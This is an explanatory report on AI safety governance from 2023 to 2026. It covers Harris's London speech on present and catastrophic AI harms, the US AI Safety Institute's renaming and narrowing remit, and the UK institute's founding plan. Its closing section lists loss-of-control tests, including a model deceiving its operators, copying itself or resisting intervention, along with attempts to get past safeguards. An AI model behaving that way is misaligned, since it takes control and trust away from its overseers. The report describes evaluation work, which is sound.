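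British officials gave the report a "narrowly defined scope" covering the risks and capabilities of frontier models, and ruled out recommendations on policy or regulation. This was sensible for a project that needed support from both Washington and Beijing. It also meant that governments could accept the report's findings without agreeing on what to do. British officials expected the report to inform the work of the United Nations, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI.

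The report has outlasted the summits' focus on safety. Bengio presented a new edition, the International AI Safety Report, in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026), the edition covers the abilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, including agents, and discusses practical measures such as model evaluations and thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

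### Later summits

South Korea and Britain kept safety as the main theme of the next summit in 2024, but Brookings describes a turn to "action" in Paris in 2025 and to spreading the use of AI in New Delhi in 2026. The United States did not join the Paris statement, but both it and China endorsed the Delhi Declaration. Kratsios, by then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the New Delhi summit that his government rejected global governance of AI. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, with innovation and the trustworthy use of AI as the two priorities, according to La Télé's *Sommet sur l’IA 2027 à Genève* (2026).

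## Vice President Harris's London speech

On the afternoon of 1 November 2023, while delegates were meeting at the Bletchley Park summit, Vice President Kamala Harris gave a speech on AI of about 15 minutes to about 250 guests at the US embassy in London. The governments at the summit had just called frontier risks "especially urgent". Harris argued that a definition of AI safety also had to include the harms AI was already doing to people.

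*Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 1, 2023* (Bilbassy-Charters, 2023) includes a background note from a White House official that listed three goals for the speech. The first was "Defining AI Safety" and urging other countries to address every kind of risk. According to the official, many people in the debate wanted governments to have "an overriding focus on the catastrophic threats", but Harris, who had often asked of AI, "existential to whom?", would use her visit to argue for action on present harms as well.

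### The argument

The transcript is Harris (2023), *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. Her argument has five steps:

1. AI could enable cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and biological weapons that endanger millions of lives. These threats are profound and "demand global action".
2. AI is also harming people now, and those harms demand action too.
3. To many people, the present harms "also feel existential".
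4. AI safety must therefore cover "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities, institutions and the most vulnerable people.
5. To make AI truly safe, "we must manage all these dangers".

She supported the third step with four cases. She asked whether it was "not existential" for a pensioner when his health plan drops him because of a faulty algorithm, for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, for a young father's family when police wrongly jail him because of biased facial recognition, and for democracy when people around the world cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-generated falsehoods.

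Both of her catastrophic examples are forms of misuse. Her full spectrum of risks didn't mention loss of control, the other risk that British ministers had chosen for the summit, although Sunak had warned a week earlier that humanity could "lose control of AI completely". Her phrase "threats to humanity as a whole" could include it.

### Real cases like her examples

Harris did not name anyone or say where her examples came from. Her facial-recognition example closely resembles the arrest of Robert Williams in January 2020. Detroit police arrested him in front of his wife and daughters after software wrongly matched his photograph to a shoplifter on security video, and they held him for about 30 hours. The investigators, who had to decide how much to trust the match, also made mistakes.

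A dispute similar to the pensioner's reached court two weeks after the speech. On 14 November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a faulty algorithm to cut off payment for elderly people's care. UnitedHealth denied that the tool made coverage decisions. The patients allegedly lost payment for treatment, whereas the pensioner in Harris's example lost membership of a plan.

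Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests and deepfake pornography among the existing dangers of AI tools. One early deepfake victim was the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, whose harassers circulated a fake pornographic video of her in April 2018. That was political harassment, but an abusive partner could use the same technique.

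For the fourth case, the Tech Oversight Project (2023), an American campaign group, pointed to Slovakia and Britain. A fake recording of a Slovak party leader spread just before the election of 30 September 2023, and one of Keir Starmer, then Britain's opposition leader, appeared on 8 October. The group wrote that deepfakes "were used to sway the electorate" in Slovakia. That may have been the aim, but it is very hard to show that they changed the result. The group also called the Starmer recording "discredited", which means people could still find out it was false.

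The first three cases were already happening to people in 2023. The fourth was closer to a forecast, though Harris presented all four as current harms. When reporters asked her about it the next day, she acknowledged that disinformation was "not new", but said AI could make it very difficult to distinguish from fact (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President in an Exchange with Reporters*). Her main evidence was Russia's interference in the 2016 US election, which happened years before ChatGPT was released.

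### Two meanings of "existential"

In debates about AI, an existential threat usually means one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. The pensioner faces a threat to his treatment and perhaps his life. Harris first said that present harms "feel" existential, then asked whether they *are*. The White House note used more careful wording, that they "can feel existential to individuals". Someone could agree that wrongful imprisonment destroys a man's life and still think a threat to eight billion lives is a different kind of problem.

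People were already using the word "existential" loosely, however. A biological weapon that endangers millions would be a catastrophe, but most of humanity would survive it. A reader commenting on *AI #41*, an edition of Zvi's newsletter about AI, pointed out that an existential threat is literally a threat to the existence of something, which need not be humanity. Harris's question about democracy is literal in that sense, because a democracy can cease to exist. On 2 November, she told reporters that people should define existential threats partly by "who they may harm".

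Her conclusion doesn't depend on the word "existential". A car safety agency investigates faulty brakes even though they don't threaten humanity's survival, and Davies and Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute had already made a similar point about food and medicines. If AI is injuring people, that is a safety problem in the ordinary sense. Harris could have gone straight from the second step to the fourth. The third made the speech more memorable but also easy for her critics to attack.

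### Priorities and responsibilities

Officials cannot work out from a definition of safety what to do first or which agency should act. A small team of testers could not have used "We must manage all these dangers" to choose between a test for hacking and a test for biased career advice. Biden's order had left nobody responsible for testing the most advanced models for bias before release, and Harris did not assign that responsibility to anyone.

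Harris asked for action on both kinds of risk and objected only to treating one as an overriding priority. British ministers had also said that they did not want to minimise bias or misinformation, so the two governments' stated positions were closer than the headlines suggested. They disagreed about whether those harms counted as "safety" problems. This mattered because both governments were about to put the word in the name of an institute, and a safety institute that ignored discrimination would be leaving out part of its job if discrimination was a safety problem.

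Another argument for Harris's position is that present harms are certain, whereas an AI-assisted pandemic may never happen. Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) quotes a harsher version from the historian David C. Brock, who went much further than Harris by calling fears about the far future "wishful worries", in contrast to "the actual agonies of the present".

Certainty is a good reason to act, but it doesn't settle how much effort each risk deserves. If there were a one in a thousand chance of an attack that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, comparable to many harms that are already happening. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected toll would be one death. Nobody in 2023 could say which figure was closer to the truth. Present harms are easier for a government to work on, because it can study real victims and check whether a remedy has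 worked.

The two kinds of harm may also have common causes. An essay in Time argued that competition and weak accountability push organisations to replace human judgement with AI too quickly, and that these pressures will become more dangerous as systems grow more capable. One of its examples was the Dutch tax administration, whose automated checks helped to falsely accuse thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The essay's argument probably supports a broad definition better than Harris's play on "existential" does, because it gives officials a reason to work on both problems together. It applies less well to biological weapons, where the main concern is a malicious user.

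### What she announced

*Vice President Kamala Harris Announces Several Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (2023), by the law firm Akin Gump, lists seven new initiatives. The most relevant to this report was the US AI Safety Institute, which Harris said would create "rigorous standards to test the safety of AI models for public use".

The second was a set of draft rules for the federal government's own use of AI, which the public could comment on until 5 December. The White House's *Vice President Harris Announces New U.S. Initiatives* (2023) describes safeguards for uses that affect people's rights or safety, in areas such as health, policing and federal benefits. Agencies would have to assess a system's effects in advance, monitor it, train its operators and give people a way to appeal. These were practical remedies for the kinds of harm in her examples, but they would apply only to federal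 agencies, not to the Detroit police or a private insurer. The White House budget office issued the final rules in March 2024 and replaced them in April 2025, under President Trump.

Harris also said that 30 countries had joined the United States in supporting principles for the military use of AI, which Washington first set out in February. The White House listed 31, including the United Kingdom. The principles call for rigorous testing, trained operators, legal review and compliance with the laws of war.

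Ten philanthropies, including the Ford, MacArthur and Open Society foundations, made what Harris called "an initial commitment of $200 million". That was more than the British taskforce's budget, but it was not all new money. The MacArthur Foundation's *Ten Foundations Commit to Progress on AI in the Public Interest* says they were "already investing" more than that sum in the same priorities, and Devex's *Major foundations form $200M funding coalition for ethical AI use* says some grants had already gone out. The priorities were democracy and rights, innovation in the public interest, workers, transparency and accountability, and international rules. The Daily Caller News Foundation (2023), a conservative outlet, objected that the funders were "largely liberal" and had supported groups that worked to censor conservative content.

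The smaller items included a White House hackathon to build tools that block fraudulent calls made with AI-generated voices, and a call for international standards to identify AI-generated content. Labeling such content can help voters recognize a faked video of a politician, but it would do less for the woman in Harris's example, since an abuser can humiliate someone with a picture that everyone knows is fake.

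Harris did not rank either kind of risk above the other, but most of the package was about harms that already existed. In the speech, she gave cyberattacks and biological weapons two sentences and later referred to them only through the general phrase about threats to humanity. Biden's order gave more detail on American plans for catastrophic risk.

Harris also differed from Sunak on regulation. He had said the previous week that countries should not rush to regulate. Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments "an initial step" and said that, without regulation and strong oversight, some technology companies put profit before their customers' wellbeing. She wanted Congress to pass laws but did not propose a particular bill. *Nations pledge to work together to contain 'catastrophic' risks of artificial intelligence* (Chan and Lawless, 2023) reported her speech as a call for Britain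 and others to "go further and faster".

### Was Washington upstaging London?

Much of the coverage was about rivalry. POLITICO's report, which the Tech Oversight Project later republished as *Kamala Harris seizes agenda as Rishi Sunak's AI summit kicks off* (2024), began with "Kamala just showed Rishi who's boss" and called the passage on present harms "a gentle rebuke". In Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023), Anand Menon, who runs the think tank UK in a Changing Europe, said that the United States had "cut across the summit" and that the timing was insensitive. Stickings (2023) pointed out in The National that the new American institute imitated one that Sunak had billed as a world first.

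According to Reuters' *US Vice President Harris calls for action* (2023), Harris had also invited several research groups to a private event at the embassy that day, so some of them might have to leave Bletchley early. A source in Britain's technology department said the American "policy blitz" was not necessarily a bad thing, but "we would obviously prefer it if guests didn't leave early".

White House officials told POLITICO that Harris had pressed colleagues since June to finish the executive order, and that she did not like to travel without something to announce. Bloomberg reported that she spoke away from the conference to get more press attention. However, a British official told Bloomberg that Washington had disclosed its plans for the institute months earlier and that the two governments had meant the announcement to coincide with the summit.

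When Harris arrived at Downing Street that evening, Sunak told her, "Your speech today was incredibly significant" (Harris (2023), in *Remarks by the Vice President Prior to a Meeting*). He told POLITICO that he was "really pleased" with the American announcements, and he welcomed the US institute at the end of the summit. A host would be expected to say such things, and Sunak didn't say whether he accepted Harris's definition.

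Matt Clifford, Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, came closer to answering Harris. He told reporters that the distinction between short-term and long-term risks was "overblown", because companies were already training models, some of them 50 times more powerful than existing ones. This fairly answers anyone who thinks frontier risks are remote. But Harris was mainly complaining about the people the discussion left out, such as a pensioner with a faulty insurance decision, and they would be no better off if biological risks were also near.

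### Hostile comment

Some British commentators thought she had trivialised the subject. In *Kamala Harris doesn't get AI* (2023), published in The Spectator Australia, Angus Colwell called the speech "14 minutes of waffle". He argued that people wrongly imprison each other, spread lies and throw pensioners off their health plans without AI's help, whereas AI "might kill all of us". He had a point, because Harris's cases show that AI can do these things, but not how often, or whether it makes more mistakes than the people it replaces. But computer criminals and biological weapons also existed before AI, so the same objection would also count against the catastrophic risks that Colwell took more seriously, and it is more useful to ask how much AI adds to each kind of risk.

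Before Harris gave the speech, Freddy Gray attacked it in *Kamala Harris's brain-dead AI plan*, predicting that she would repeat the themes of Biden's order. He accused the White House of "politicising AI" by presenting racial equity as a safety measure, and feared that the government would force companies to train falsehoods into their models. This greatly overstated the order, which mostly directed agencies to issue guidance on discrimination and enforce existing law, and did not tell companies what views their chatbots should express.

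Gray's column has held up better as a political warning. Colwell also predicted that AI would divide people into partisan camps, and the Republican Party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas". A remit limited to weapons and cyberattacks might have been easier for both parties to support. But that concerns an institute's chances of survival and doesn't show that discrimination falls outside safety.

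American Republicans criticised the speech at the time too. The Washington Examiner (2023) reported that the Republican National Committee had circulated clips of it, and described the trip as a chance for Harris to improve her political standing. In a September poll, 36% of respondents approved of her and 56% disapproved.

### Support from Congress and campaigners

On 31 October, three Democratic senators and 20 House members had written to Harris asking her to promote "an inclusive definition of AI safety" at the summit. Markey and Jacobs (2023) and their colleagues accepted that global security risks were "an important priority" but wanted urgent action on existing harms to workers, consumers and marginalised communities. They cited "AI Safety on Whose Terms?", a July article in Science by the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser.

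The lawmakers' letter probably did not change the speech. On the day of the letter, *Kamala Harris to urge AI summit to look beyond doomsday risks* (Stickings, 2023) already reported that Harris would speak about the "full spectrum of risks". The next day, Jacobs and Markey welcomed her definition as "a significant step in the right direction" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Following Speech on AI at US Embassy in London*, 2023).

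The Tech Oversight Project's letter of 10 November thanked Harris for drawing attention to immediate harms. Its 19 signatories included Access Now, Public Citizen and the two largest American teachers' unions. They also welcomed the US institute, which they expected to help protect people from "the dangers of A.I." They therefore had reason to expect it to work on more than catastrophic risk.

CSIS described the speech as arguably "a more diplomatic version" of what many sceptics were saying about the summit. That seems right, since Scientific American's article had dismissed the danger to humanity as imaginary, while Harris called it profound. Because she acknowledged the catastrophic risks first, people who worried about them could accept the rest of her argument.

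She took the same message to Bletchley on 2 November. A White House official said in a briefing that she planned to ask other leaders for coordinated action against lenders, landlords and medical professionals who used discriminatory algorithms (Green, 2023, *Vice Presidential Pool Reports of November 2, 2023*). Afterwards, a reporter asked whether those leaders were moving towards her view. Harris replied that the American voice had been "significant" and talked about getting civil society a seat at the table, but did not name a government that had changed its position.

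In July 2024 the White House said that Biden's order and the speech's "calls to action" had prompted agencies across the government to act (*Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). The order had already given those agencies tasks and deadlines, so it is hard to tell how much the speech added.

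## The US AI Safety Institute

On 1 November 2023, Vice President Harris, the Commerce Department and the White House each described the new US AI Safety Institute. Harris had just argued that AI safety should include harms such as discrimination, but only the White House's description included any work for the institute on such harms.

### Three descriptions in one day

Harris described the institute's job in one sentence, saying it would create standards for testing the safety of models "for public use". That could cover any AI product ordinary people encounter, including a simple hiring program. She did not say who would run the tests.

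The Department of Commerce (2023) put more weight on frontier models. It wanted the institute to lead the government's work on AI safety and trust, "particularly for evaluating the most advanced AI models". The institute would help develop standards for testing models and for authenticating AI-generated content. It would also give researchers test environments in which to "evaluate emerging AI risks and address known impacts". Known impacts presumably included harms AI was already causing, but officials gave no examples.

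The White House (2023) gave the longest list of tasks. The institute would put NIST's risk framework into practice by creating tools and benchmarks for "evaluating and mitigating dangerous capabilities", and would conduct evaluations itself, including red-teaming. It would also write technical guidance for regulators considering new rules or enforcement. The guidance would cover the labelling of AI-generated content, algorithmic discrimination, transparency and privacy.

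All three descriptions were about methods for testing AI. None gave the institute power to stop a release or mentioned loss of control. Only the White House clearly expected the institute to run tests itself, which was more than Biden's order had required of NIST two days earlier. The other two descriptions left open whether the institute would test models or mainly write standards and provide facilities for others.

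The White House's item on discrimination was also fairly weak. The institute would advise regulators on how to identify and reduce discrimination but had no instructions to look for it in unreleased models. Its leaders could have chosen to do so under its general power to run evaluations.

In *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (December 2023), the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC) wrote that the United States should lead not only in the science of testing models but also in measuring AI's "human and societal impacts", with a focus on marginalised communities.

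### What it meant to be part of NIST

The Commerce Department put the institute inside NIST, a respected agency with long experience of working with industry. But NIST has no regulatory powers, so the institute could not demand a model from a company, fine anyone or delay a launch. Even the reports that Biden's order required went to the Bureau of Industry and Security.

NIST usually works by bringing many organisations together. On 2 November, NIST (2023) invited applications for an AI Safety Institute Consortium, which it called "a core element" of the institute. Any organisation could join if it had expertise, products, data or models to contribute, and NIST wanted "impacted communities" to take part as well as companies. The expertise it sought included AI metrology (the science of measuring AI systems), responsible AI, economic analysis and methods for studying a system together with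 the people who use it. A specialist in discrimination would have fitted these criteria much better than the measure Ian Hogarth was using in London, "years of frontier AI experience".

Consortium members had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement, or CRADA. These agreements let a federal agency contribute staff, equipment and facilities to joint research, but not money, which suited the institute because it had almost no funding. The consortium had about 280 members by October 2024, including leading AI companies, so the firms whose models the institute would test were also helping to develop the testing methods.

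The Commerce Department set up the institute inside NIST "at the direction of President Biden", using powers the agency already had rather than a new law. This was quick and avoided a long negotiation in Congress. It also meant that a later Commerce secretary could change the institute's name and purpose, or close it, without asking Congress.

### The first $10 million

The institute began without its own appropriation. In January 2024, two Republican and two Democratic senators asked for $10 million to set it up (Nextgov/FCW, *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research*, 2024). On 22 February, six House members made the same request for fiscal year 2024, which had begun the previous October (Haley Stevens's office, *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership*, 2024). In March, Congress agreed to let NIST spend up to $10 million on the institute,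 a tenth of Hogarth's earlier estimate for a single frontier training run.

Some of the same lawmakers had already questioned how the institute would spend money. On 14 December 2023, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to Laurie Locascio, NIST's director. They understood that NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety through the institute, but they had seen no public notice inviting applications. They asked how NIST would choose the recipients and make sure the research was good.

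They also complained that AI safety researchers often cited one another's work without enough criticism from outside experts, and that the researchers disagreed about the field's scope and basic definitions. They wanted NIST to hold these researchers to the same standards as other scientists with federal funding.

This worry was reasonable, because the government had just defined the institute's job in three ways. Without an agreed definition of AI safety, the first grant recipients could have set one in practice. But Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Haley Stevens and Zoe Lofgren, both Democrats, signed the letter and then the February request for $10 million, so the letter was not an attack on the institute.

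### 2024: the remit becomes specific

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo chose the institute's first leaders in February 2024 (Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*). The director was Elizabeth Kelly, a lawyer and White House economic adviser who had worked on the parts of Biden's order that dealt with competition, privacy, workers and consumers. The chief technology officer was Elham Tabassi, who had led the development of NIST's risk framework. Both backgrounds suited a broad remit. Kelly described the mandate as "to develop guidelines, evaluate models, and pursue fundamental research", and said the tasks in Biden's order would come first.

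In April, Raimondo named Paul Christiano head of AI safety. Christiano, an alignment researcher, had sat on the British taskforce's advisory board. His job was to design and run tests of frontier models, focusing on capabilities that mattered for national security. His appointment probably did more to determine what the institute would look for than any of the descriptions from November.

Raimondo published the institute's strategic vision on 21 May, as governments met for the AI summit in Seoul. Its three goals were to advance the science of AI safety, spread good safety practices, and support the institutions and communities working on the subject. The institute planned to test advanced models for "potential and emerging risks", write guidelines on evaluation, and carry out technical research. The vision made clear that the institute would test models itself, but its goals were too general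 to establish which harms had priority.

In July 2024, NIST published a generative AI companion to its risk framework, covering 12 kinds of risk, including harmful bias, loss of privacy and help with weapons. At the same time, the safety institute published its first guidelines, in draft, on how developers should manage the misuse of dual-use foundation models. NIST as a whole had therefore kept the broad remit, while the institute was concentrating on deliberate misuse.

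In late August, the institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that would give it access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to the terms quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The institute and the companies would also do joint research on testing and reducing risks. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the test results and did not include all the frontier companies. But they gave the US institute a chance to examine models before the public could use them, which NIST's standards work could not provide.

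By the end of October, the institute had completed its first pre-release test of an AI model, according to the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024). It worked with the British institute to test an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They tested the model's abilities in biology, hacking and software development, and how well its safeguards worked, but did not test it for discrimination.

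That same month, Biden issued a national security memorandum that made the institute central to testing advanced models across the government and told it to work with the intelligence agencies. Within a year, the institute's remit had in practice become frontier models and national security, although nobody had withdrawn the White House's original list.

### January 2025: the order goes, the institute stays

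President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This removed the legal instructions behind much of the institute's work but did not abolish the institute, which the order had never mentioned.

Three days later he signed a replacement, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence" (Federal Register, 2025). It called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". His advisers had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and agencies had to suspend, revise or rescind any of it that conflicted with the new policy. The institute was an obvious candidate, because NIST had described it as part of its response to Biden's order.

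In March, before any change to the institute's name, Wired reported that NIST had sent consortium members a revised agreement. It no longer listed AI safety, responsible AI or AI fairness among the skills NIST wanted from them, and it gave priority to reducing "ideological bias". The administration had also left the institute out of its delegation to the Paris summit in February. But the testing work continued, and that month the institute announced a research agreement with the company Scale AI.

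In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) described a draft announcement that would have kept "safety" in the institute's name and left its responsibilities largely unchanged. Meanwhile, the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House China Committee (2025) asked the Commerce Department to use the institute to study China's progress in AI.

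### June 2025: a new name and a new list

On 3 June, in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint was odd because the institute's standards were voluntary and it had never had the power to limit anyone.

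The mission published by the Department of Commerce was more precise than anything from 2023. The centre would:

- write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry develop voluntary standards
- sign voluntary agreements with AI companies and lead unclassified tests of capabilities that might threaten national security
- compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and follow how widely foreign systems were spreading
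- look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, such as backdoors
- develop tests with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies
- oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments"

The centre was to focus its national security testing on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". These were close to the dangerous capabilities in Biden's order and to what Christiano's team had been testing. The list did not include discrimination, privacy or content authentication. Studying foreign AI was a new stated purpose, and so was the diplomatic task, which is unusual for a technical testing body.

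Observers disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Carvao (2025), writing for the Harvard Kennedy School, thought the new name marked a turn away from long-term risks and public accountability, towards "innovation, speed, and global competitiveness above all".

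MacKenzie was closer to the truth about the tests, which still covered much the same dangers. Carvao had a better case on the remit as a whole, because it no longer tied the centre to civil rights and now included promoting American industry. But the institute had done little testing for discrimination even when its remit allowed it, so the remit changed more than the testing did.

### Executive Order 14409

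A year later, Trump gave part of the testing role to the intelligence services. He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had shown officials how quickly AI could find weaknesses in computer networks. The order's full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The order created a category of "covered frontier models", defined only by a model's ability to carry out or assist cyber operations. Agencies had 60 days to develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which collects foreign intelligence and protects military networks, decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency lead the work. They need only consult the Commerce Department, which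 acts through the director of NIST, and the order does not mention the centre.

Companies can choose to take part in a review, which would work as follows:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as covered.
2. If so, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days.
3. The developer then releases the model to other "trusted partners", which it chooses together with the government so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

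The order bars using this section to require a licence or approval for new models. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that an earlier draft had allowed 90 days, and that Trump postponed the signing because companies feared too much regulation. That draft also lacked the reference to NIST's director, so someone in the administration apparently wanted to make sure the agency had a part.

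A model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but poor at hacking would not be covered. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model had included both dangers, as well as deception of human overseers. The centre can still test such a model under its own agreements, and lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) thought the government might build its new reviews on the centre's existing tests.

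The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the voluntary scheme would miss models if big developers declined to join, if officials defined covered models too narrowly, or if the review was too short to find the problems. But the government could also compel companies. The service noted that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that knows the government might do this has a good reason to volunteer for review.

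Outsiders have had trouble judging the result. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that officials had finished the framework by 3 August but had not disclosed it or its tests. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still secret on 10 September. There is good reason to keep some tests for hacking secret, since companies could otherwise train their models to pass them, but that applies much less to which agency does what.

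### The centre in late 2026

At the end of September 2026, Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence" (IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026)). By late October the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* repeats the June 2025 mission almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Taken literally, the new name would restrict the centre to systems far more capable than people, but officials evidently use "superintelligence" for the same systems they previously called AI.

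Its leadership has changed more than its mission. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months (PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026)). The head of NIST then took over as acting director.

In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a new informal arrangement in which the centre's officials reported to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who asked not to be named. Critics feared the White House might alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. The centre still received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

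The Associated Press also reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that in August members of Congress had begun asking why. But by early December, NIST was inviting comments on the centre's draft guidance for measuring "uplift", the extra help that AI gives a user, and had announced its advice on preparing for incidents while training and testing models. The members' complaint was about reports on how safely particular systems performed. The centre had published assessments of Chinese models that year, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Guidance on how to test is useful to other testers, but it does not give the public the government's findings on American companies' models.

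### Which functions remain

| Function announced in November 2023 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Guidelines and voluntary standards for testing | Continues, with security as the main purpose |
| Testing the most advanced models | Continues for unclassified tests; the NSA decides which models are covered for cyber review |
| Joint research with outside organisations | Continues |
| A large consortium | NIST has one with six task groups, focused on innovation and adoption |
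| Test environments for researchers | Another part of NIST is launching one |
| Standards for authenticating content | Not in the centre's mission |
| Guidance for regulators on discrimination, transparency and privacy | Not in the centre's mission |
| Cooperation with foreign institutes | Continues, alongside the newer task of opposing foreign regulation |

The new test environment is a good example of work that has continued after being moved. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST plans to grade models on data it keeps private, so that developers cannot have trained on the answers. NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division runs the programme.

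The agreement with Scale AI produced its first benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026. Its 600 chemistry questions, such as how to carry out a particular kind of synthesis, could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. Scale tested about 30 frontier models, which were right about half the time, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they identified a question as possibly dangerous. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern (FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026)).

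DualChem shows how the 2023 design can still work. A small government team contributed its knowledge of the threat and a company the capacity to build a test, though no law required either to take part. Scale had asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. Officials could have asked a partner for a test of biased career advice in the same way if such testing had still been part of their job.

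### A place in law

Congress may yet write the centre's mandate into law. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for Obernolte's bill, which would establish the centre by statute as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, with up to $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)). A statute would make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect the centre. The committee also approved a separate bill for NIST to support research on the origin of digital content, one of the tasks the centre had lost.

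Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" for the number of responsibilities in his own bill and proposed $100 million. He also tried to remove a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He withdrew both amendments because nobody yet knew the right numbers, and planned to return to the question before the full House voted.

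## The UK AI Safety Institute

Rishi Sunak announced Britain's AI Safety Institute at the Royal Society on 26 October 2023, six days before Vice President Harris spoke in London. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) said the institute would test new types of AI, "exploring all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme. A month earlier, his ministers had left bias and misinformation off the agenda for the Bletchley summit.

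He spent much more of the speech on other dangers. He warned that AI could make it easier to build chemical and biological weapons and could help terrorists and criminals. In the most extreme case, he said, humanity could lose control of it. He told people not to lose sleep over this risk, which some experts thought would never happen, but argued that leaders had to take it seriously when so many AI developers were worried.

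Sunak did not want to rush into regulation, and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He wanted the government to learn to test models first, arguing that companies were competing to build the best ones quickly and that only governments could properly assess national security threats. This is a good argument for state testing on weapons and hacking, where officials have secret knowledge that outsiders lack, but a weaker one on bias, which universities and campaign groups can also test for if they have access to the models.

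### The founding paper

The government launched the institute on 2 November, the summit's second day, and Michelle Donelan presented its founding document, DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), to Parliament. The document gives the institute the mission to "minimise surprise", for Britain and for people everywhere, when AI improves quickly or in ways that nobody foresaw.

Avoiding surprise is an odd goal for a safety body, because a government could meet it by foreseeing a disaster and doing nothing to prevent it. But the goal suits an organisation that can only study and warn. It also fits sudden jumps in ability better than it fits bias, which researchers already expected to find in language models.

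The institute would have three functions:

1. to develop and run evaluations of advanced AI systems, covering their capabilities, their safety and security, and their effects on society
2. to carry out basic research on AI safety and bring in outside researchers
3. to exchange information, on a voluntary basis, with other governments, companies, academics, civil society and the public

DSIT expected the first evaluations to cover four areas, and thought the list would probably grow:

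- Dual-use capabilities: whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, misuse biology or chemistry, acquire weapons, or run a large disinformation campaign.
- Societal impacts: psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- System safety and security: how easily a determined person could get past a model's safeguards or steal the model.
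- Loss of control: whether a model could deceive its operators, copy itself, adapt when people tried to intervene, or help to create more powerful systems.

Testers could examine one chatbot in all four areas. They might ask it for help with a nerve agent, compare the advice it gives rich and poor teenagers, try to trick it into ignoring its rules, and check whether it lied to the person supervising it.

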